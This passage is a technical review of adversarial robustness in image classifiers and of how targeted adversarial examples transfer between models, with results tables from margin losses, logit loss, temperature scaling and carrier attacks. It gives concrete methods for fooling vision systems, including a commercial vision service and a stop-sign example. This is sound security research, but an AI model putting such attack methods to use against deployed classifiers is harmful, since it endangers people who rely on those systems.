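Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, treat DyART as a more elaborate version of the large-margin loss and add its components to that loss. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255, once using Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and once using the full AutoAttack suite. For each variant, the table shows the network that did best against Auto-PGD.

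| Training | Unaltered | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With a first phase of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With that phase and DyART's exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB in place of the linear estimate | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
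| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Neither the initial phase of ordinary training nor the exponential penalty increased robustness under AutoAttack, although Brooks and colleagues conclude that both do. The network that scored best against Auto-PGD, at 49.26%, resisted the full AutoAttack ensemble on about one image in 800, so its score reflects a weakness in Auto-PGD rather than large input margins.

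The shortcut in the large-margin loss could explain this pattern. If the shortcut makes the logits grow, cross-entropy attacks would lose their gradient, while attacks that don't depend on the logits' scale would still succeed. Measuring the networks' logits would test this explanation, but the study doesn't report them.

A more accurate distance estimate didn't help by itself either. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates how the margin changes with the network's weights, rather than treating part of that calculation as a constant. This is plausible, but they infer it by elimination, since no run added the correct gradient and changed nothing else. The study also didn't include a network with ordinary adversarial training, so we can't tell from it whether DyART's 33.24% is good for a VGG-16.

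### Robust accuracy in 2026

Extra training images have raised robust accuracy more than margin-based losses have. DyART reached 63.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images added to the training set, nine points more than without them. Kanai and colleagues reached 59.3% with ordinary adversarial training and a million generated images, and their own loss raised this by only 1.6 points.

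In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained larger networks on generated images and reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the most robust model that Melamed and colleagues attacked in 2024 kept 59.84% accuracy. The best models of 2026 are probably at least this robust, but a model with 74% accuracy under attack still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images.

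### Did anyone measure chosen errors?

In all the robust accuracies above, any wrong label counts as a failure, even where AutoAttack targeted a particular class. None of these studies reports targeted success for each pair of source and target classes, so they test only part of the margin-based explanation.

Enlarging the input margin gives some protection against targeted attacks, because no target can be closer than the nearest error. But it doesn't ensure that the distance to every target grows. Suppose an image is 2 away from "yield" and 10 away from "speed limit", and training changes these distances to 4 and 5. The input margin has doubled, but an attacker with a budget of 6 can now reach "speed limit", which was out of range before.

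The large-margin loss could address this because it has a separate penalty for each wrong class. Someone worried about one particular mistake could set a larger distance γ for that pair of classes. But Elsayed and colleagues used the same γ for every class, and on ImageNet they penalised only the highest-scoring wrong class. MMA training uses the distance to the nearest error, whichever class that is, and DyART's soft boundary combines all the wrong classes.

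A researcher could test whether margins explain targeted attacks by training two networks that differ only in the margin required between one pair of classes, then measuring how often targeted attacks succeed for every pair. If the explanation is right, attacks on that pair in particular should succeed less often in the network trained with the larger margin. Results for the other pairs would show whether the boundary had simply moved closer to other images.

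## When does a targeted attack carry over to another model?

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a model has to build the altered image on a substitute model and then use it against the original model. If the original model also misclassifies the image, the attack has transferred. A targeted attack transfers only if the original model also ranks the target class first, which means the target margin has to be positive on that model too.

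The altered stop-sign photo had logits of 2.8 for "stop", 3.3 for "yield" and 1.2 for "speed limit", so "yield" led by 0.5. If a second model's logits differed from these by up to 0.3, it could give "stop" 3.1 and "yield" 3.0, and the attack would fail. In general, if no logit differs by more than e between the two models, the target margin differs by at most 2e, so an attack transfers if its target margin on the substitute is above 2e. The attacker doesn't know e, but a larger margin allows for a larger e, so the attacker has a reason to push the image well past the boundary instead of stopping as soon as the label changes.

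### Why chosen labels rarely transferred

Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones because any mistake counts, even if the two models make different mistakes, but their success still depends on the second model. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared many transfer attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). With a budget of 16/255, a basic ten-step attack changed the label of 99.6% of images on ResNet-50, the substitute, but 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer. A stronger method raised the rates on VGG-16 and the transformer to 84.6% and 46.3%.

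Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that targeted examples from early attacks almost never kept their target label on another model, as cited in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020). One remedy was to attack an ensemble of substitute models, so that the same change had to work on all of them.

Li and colleagues attribute two further problems to the cross-entropy loss. First, its gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises. Their attack uses momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total, so the older, larger gradients dominate and later steps hardly change direction. Second, cross-entropy pushes down the source class only in proportion to that class's probability, which soon becomes tiny, so the image may stay close to the source class.

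Their replacement loss has two parts. The first is the Poincaré distance between the rescaled logits u and a vector v that is almost the target's one-hot label:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

As u approaches the target, the denominator shrinks, so the gradient grows instead of fading. The second part is a triplet loss, which compares the angle between the logits and the target label with the angle between the logits and the source label. If both logits are positive, it simplifies to

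max(0, γ − (z_t − z_y)/‖z‖)

This is a penalty on a small pairwise margin, measured relative to the length of the whole logit vector. With the paper's γ = 0.007, the penalty is zero once the target logit exceeds the source logit by 0.7% of that length.

The researchers took six ImageNet networks, attacked five of them together for 20 steps, and tested the resulting images on the sixth. Averaged over the six choices of held-out network, the targeted success rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance, and 38.0% with both parts. Adversarially trained networks were much harder to attack. The best version reached at most 18.1% on any of the three tested.

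### More steps and a simpler loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that 20 steps are too few for targeted attacks, which keep improving long after untargeted attacks reach their best transfer. They ran up to 300 steps and replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −z_t, which is minimized by raising the target's logit, z_t. The gradient of this loss with respect to z_t is always −1, however confident the substitute model becomes.

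All their attacks also used momentum, smoothed the gradient, and randomly resized and padded the image at each step. Random resizing helped most, probably because it keeps the attack from relying on details that only the substitute responds to. The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 for images made using ResNet-50.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
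| Poincaré distance and triplet loss | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses were almost equal after 20 steps, so a short test would have missed most of the logit loss's advantage. A short test can also rank losses in the wrong order. On ensembles of similar networks, the loss from Li and colleagues reached 56.8% after 20 steps, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy, but after 100 steps it was behind, at 84.4% compared with 87.7%.

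The choice of models mattered as much as the choice of loss. With the logit loss and 300 steps, Inception-v3 classified only 9.4% of the images built on ResNet-50 as their target class. DenseNet-121 did so for 13.2% of the images built on VGG-16 and 5.3% of those built on Inception-v3.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit loss with TTP, a method that trains a separate perturbation generator for each target class. With ResNet-50 as the only substitute and a budget of 16/255, TTP did slightly better on DenseNet-121, at 79.6% against 75.9%. With four ResNets as substitutes, the logit loss did better, at 99.4% against 92.9%, and its lead grew at 8/255, to 92.6% against 63.2%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) adds that training and storing a generator for every ImageNet class would take too much computation and storage to be practical.

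On Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss raised targeted success from 7% to 18%, while untargeted success was 51% with either loss. The service returns up to ten labels, and a targeted attack counted as successful if the target or a similar class appeared anywhere in the list. The test used 100 images, so small differences between methods on this service mean little.

### Keeping the target margin growing

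*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attributes these results to the target margin on the substitute model. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as this margin grows, and with two classes and a margin of 10, its weight is only about 0.00005. In attacks on ResNet-50, the margin under cross-entropy rose quickly and levelled off, and then the logits of the target and competing classes fell together. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing, and transfer improved with it.

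The paper tests three ways to avoid this plateau:

- Temperature divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 5, a margin of 10 counts as 2, and the gradient's weight is 0.12.
- The adaptive margin method divides the logits by the gap between the highest two. Once the target leads, the rescaled gap is always 1, so the target's probability can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.
- The cosine method ignores the other classes and turns the image's features toward the target's weight vector w_t, by maximising the cosine of the angle between them.

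The table shows targeted success after 300 steps at 16/255.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 77.8% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive margin | 76.5% | 12.2% | 14.5% |
| Cosine | 77.2% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 and cosine | 82.4% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

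The logit loss is close to temperature scaling with a very high T. At such a T, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, so the gradient in feature space is (w̄ − w_t)/T, where w̄ is the average of all the weight vectors. On ImageNet networks w̄ is close to zero, which leaves −w_t/T. This differs from the logit loss's gradient, −w_t, only by the factor 1/T. As expected, T = 100 gave 72.3% on DenseNet-121, almost the same as the logit loss.

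Using a temperature also improved trained generators. With T = 5 and ResNet-50 as the substitute, generators for ten target classes averaged 90.2% success on four other networks, compared with 79.7% for TTP. The paper reports higher averages, 92.0% and 83.1%, because it includes the substitute.

### Does the margin cause transfer?

In the experiments, changing the loss raised both the margin and the transfer rate. But changing the loss also changes which features the attack adds to the image, so the larger margin could be a by-product of whatever makes the attack transfer.

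The size of the margin on the substitute can't by itself cause an attack to transfer, because rescaling the substitute's logits changes every margin but not which images transfer. At most, the margin measures how far an attack has pushed an image into the target class's region on that substitute.

The fading gradient doesn't fully explain the plateau's effect on transfer either. These attacks use only the signs of the gradient, so its size matters mainly through momentum. Temperature can change the signs only when there are more than two classes, because it does so by changing how much weight each rival gets relative to the others. If two rivals have logits of 10 and 5, cross-entropy gives the first 148 times as much weight as the second at T = 1, but only 2.7 times as much at T = 5. At a higher temperature, the attack therefore pushes the target ahead of many classes at once. This could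 help on a second model, where a different rival may be the strongest.

Several other results are hard to explain by the margin alone:

- The same images built on ResNet-50 with T = 5 succeeded 77.8% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 12.2% on Inception-v3. Their margins on the substitute were identical, so the difference must come from the second model.
- When the target was the lowest-ranked class on the unaltered image, the adaptive margin method reached 23.0%, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 66.3% for the cosine method.
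- Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is based directly on the target margin, consistently transferred worse than the logit loss.
- A method that varies the attacked image more strongly, object-based diverse input, helped VGG-16 far more than any change of loss did. With T = 5, it averaged 41.9% over nine other models. Without it, no loss reached more than 15% on any model tested.

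The figures for low-ranked targets need some caution. In what should be the same test, Zhao and colleagues reported 25.1% for cross-entropy on the lowest-ranked class, while *Logit Margin Matters* reports 7.0%. Their figures for the logit loss differ by no more than half a percentage point.

Shared features offer another explanation. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size, the perturbations began to resemble objects of the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that many models learn, whereas untargeted transfer can succeed without them. A longer attack would add more of these features and raise the target class's score on both models. An attack that exploits a flaw found only in the substitute could raise the substitute's margin just as much and still fail to transfer.

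The margin may still be useful for improving the loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) notes that the logit loss can let the source class's logit rise along with the target's, and proposes a balanced version that also holds the source logit down. To test whether the margin alone explains transfer, a researcher could attack the same images with different losses, stop each attack at the same target margin, and compare how often the results transfer. If it does, the transfer rates should be equal.

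### A margin bound for an unseen model

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) prove a condition under which the target class must remain a second model's top prediction. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image really contains. Let g be the target's probability under this classifier minus the highest other probability. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second model's probabilities from the ideal ones, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

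The proof has three steps:

1. By Pinsker's inequality, no class's probability differs between the two classifiers by more than √(D/2).
2. In the worst case, the target loses this much and its strongest rival gains as much, so the margin falls by at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).
3. The target therefore stays first if √(2D) is less than g, which means D < g²/2.

Suppose the ideal classifier gives the target a probability of 0.75, its strongest rival 0.15 and all other classes 0.10 combined. Then g = 0.6, and the attack carries over if D is below 0.18. A divergence of 0.18 limits each probability's change to 0.3, which could at worst leave the target and the rival tied at 0.45. The bound is slightly cautious, because a second model with those tied probabilities would have a divergence of 0.22.

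This result extends to a population of models. If the average divergence is at most κ, the attack transfers to at least a fraction 1 − 2κ/g² of the models. With g = 0.6, an average divergence of 0.018 guarantees transfer to at least 90% of models, while an average of 0.09 guarantees only 50%.

Nobody can calculate D or the margin g in practice, because both depend on an ideal classifier that doesn't exist. D also depends on the second model's probabilities, which an attacker without query access can't see. An ideal classifier would still recognise the dog in a slightly altered photograph of a dog, so g is likely to be negative on an ordinary adversarial image, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

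Jiang and colleagues' own images may have the same problem. Their attack adds a "carrier", a less prominent second object in the background, which sometimes belongs to the target class. In 5,398 of 5,400 images, most of the human judges chose the original subject over the target as the main content. If an ideal classifier agreed with them, g would be negative on nearly all of these images.

The same proof works with the substitute in place of the ideal classifier, which would make g measurable. But a successful attack soon brings the target's probability on the substitute close to 1. D is then nearly the second model's cross-entropy for the target, so keeping D below 0.5 requires the second model to already give the target a probability above 0.61. This version also doesn't explain why transfer improves as the logit margin grows beyond 10, because g is already almost 1 there. *Contract And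 Conquer* (2026) points out that even transfer attacks that work well aren't guaranteed to succeed on the model under attack.

### Some images transfer more easily

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They aimed each attack at a random wrong class and tried up to four more classes if it failed. Their L-infinity attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255. They counted an attack as transferred if it changed another network's label to any other class, not just the target. Each image had 42 possible transfers, from each of the seven networks to the other six.

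Averaged over the three attack methods, 585 images transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. Across 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each, transfer rates between the same two networks varied by up to 12.5 percentage points, enough to reverse many published comparisons between methods.

The ratio of an image's second-highest probability to its highest partly predicted whether the image would transfer. This ratio equals e^(−m) for an image with a logit margin of m, so it is 0.22 for the unaltered stop-sign photo, which has a margin of 1.5. The correlation between the ratio and the number of transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.42 for PGD with momentum. Images with small logit margins therefore tended to transfer more often. Leaving out the images with extreme ratios reduced the largest difference between samples from 12.5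 to 7.6 points. These results concern untargeted transfer, so they don't show whether a small pairwise margin to one class makes that class easier to reach on another model.

### Models with different labels

A targeted attack can transfer even if the substitute has no logit for the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, trained substitutes and second models on separate groups of ImageNet classes. They first recorded how the second model labelled ordinary images from the substitute's classes. If it often labelled lizards as snakes, for example, the attack could aim for "snake" on the second model by pushing images toward "lizard" on the substitute.

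The researchers compared a cross-entropy attack with one on the substitute's inner layers. The inner-layer attack uses small extra classifiers to make an image's features resemble those of the proxy class and differ from the original ones. The table shows targeted success averaged over six other models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Target on the second model | Proxy on the substitutes | Cross-entropy | Feature attack |
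|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog groups | Spaniels | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Both attacks ran for only ten steps, which probably put cross-entropy at a disadvantage. Still, the feature attack succeeded even though the substitute has no logit for the target class, so transfer doesn't require a target margin on the substitute. But a good proxy isn't enough. The second model often labelled boats as large vehicles, yet attacks using that proxy almost always failed.

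The success rate also depended on the image's original class. With "insect" as the proxy for "beetle", it ranged from 16% on images of fungi to 51% on images of terriers. An attacker who can choose the starting image could pick one from an easier class.

Transfer can also give a query-based attack a better starting point. For the target "mustelids", the group that includes weasels, the transferred feature attack succeeded 24% of the time on its own and 81% when followed by 1,000 queries to the second model. Without the transferred attack, 1,000 queries succeeded 30% of the time.

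The method also worked between ImageNet models and models trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The feature attack succeeded 80.8% of the time for "shoe shop", a label that both sets include. It succeeded 59.5% of the time for "campsite", with "mountain tent" as the proxy, but only 6.6% of the time for "hot spring", with "geyser" as the proxy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks often use a different substitute model, perturbation budget or definition of success, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean a stronger method. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fixes some of these choices. It uses ResNet-50 as the default substitute, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps for targeted attacks, and tests the images on convolutional networks, vision transformers and defended models.

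*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, as its substitute. Its attack transferred better than the logit loss and the methods from *Logit Margin Matters*, but those used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the substitute. The improvement could therefore come from the attack, the substitute, or both. Transfer to transformers was limited, which the paper attributes to how much they differ from convolutional networks.

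Jiang and colleagues tested their carrier attack on 600 pairs of subjects and target classes, using ResNet-50 as the substitute and averaging the results over five other networks. An image generator could redraw the picture with no limit on pixel changes, and an attack succeeded if the other network ranked the target among its top five classes. Without a carrier, the attack succeeded 2.2% of the time, and the target ranked first only 0.2% of the time. When the carrier was an object of the target class, the three versions of the attack succeeded 34.2%, 52.1% and 55.1% of the time.

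Much of this success comes from having the target object in the picture. Before any attack, the second models already ranked the target in their top five on about 36% of the images with a carrier from the target class. The attack also contributes, since excluding all images with the target already in the top five lowered the strongest version's success only from 30.1% to 26.2%, averaged over carriers that did and didn't belong to the target class.

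The table compares the carrier attack with two older results.

| Attack | Substitute | Largest pixel change | Rank the target needs | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss (2020) | Four ResNets | 16/255 | First | 99.4% on DenseNet-121 |
| Generators with T = 5 (2023) | ResNet-50 | 16/255 | First | 90.2%, average of four networks |
| Target-class carrier (2026) | ResNet-50 | No limit | Top five | 55.1%, average of five networks |

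The older attacks scored higher under stricter rules, but they were tested on models that were easier to fool. Each was tested with ten target classes and only on convolutional networks, several of them closely related to the substitutes. The carrier attack was tested with 30 target classes on five networks, including a transformer, Swin-B.
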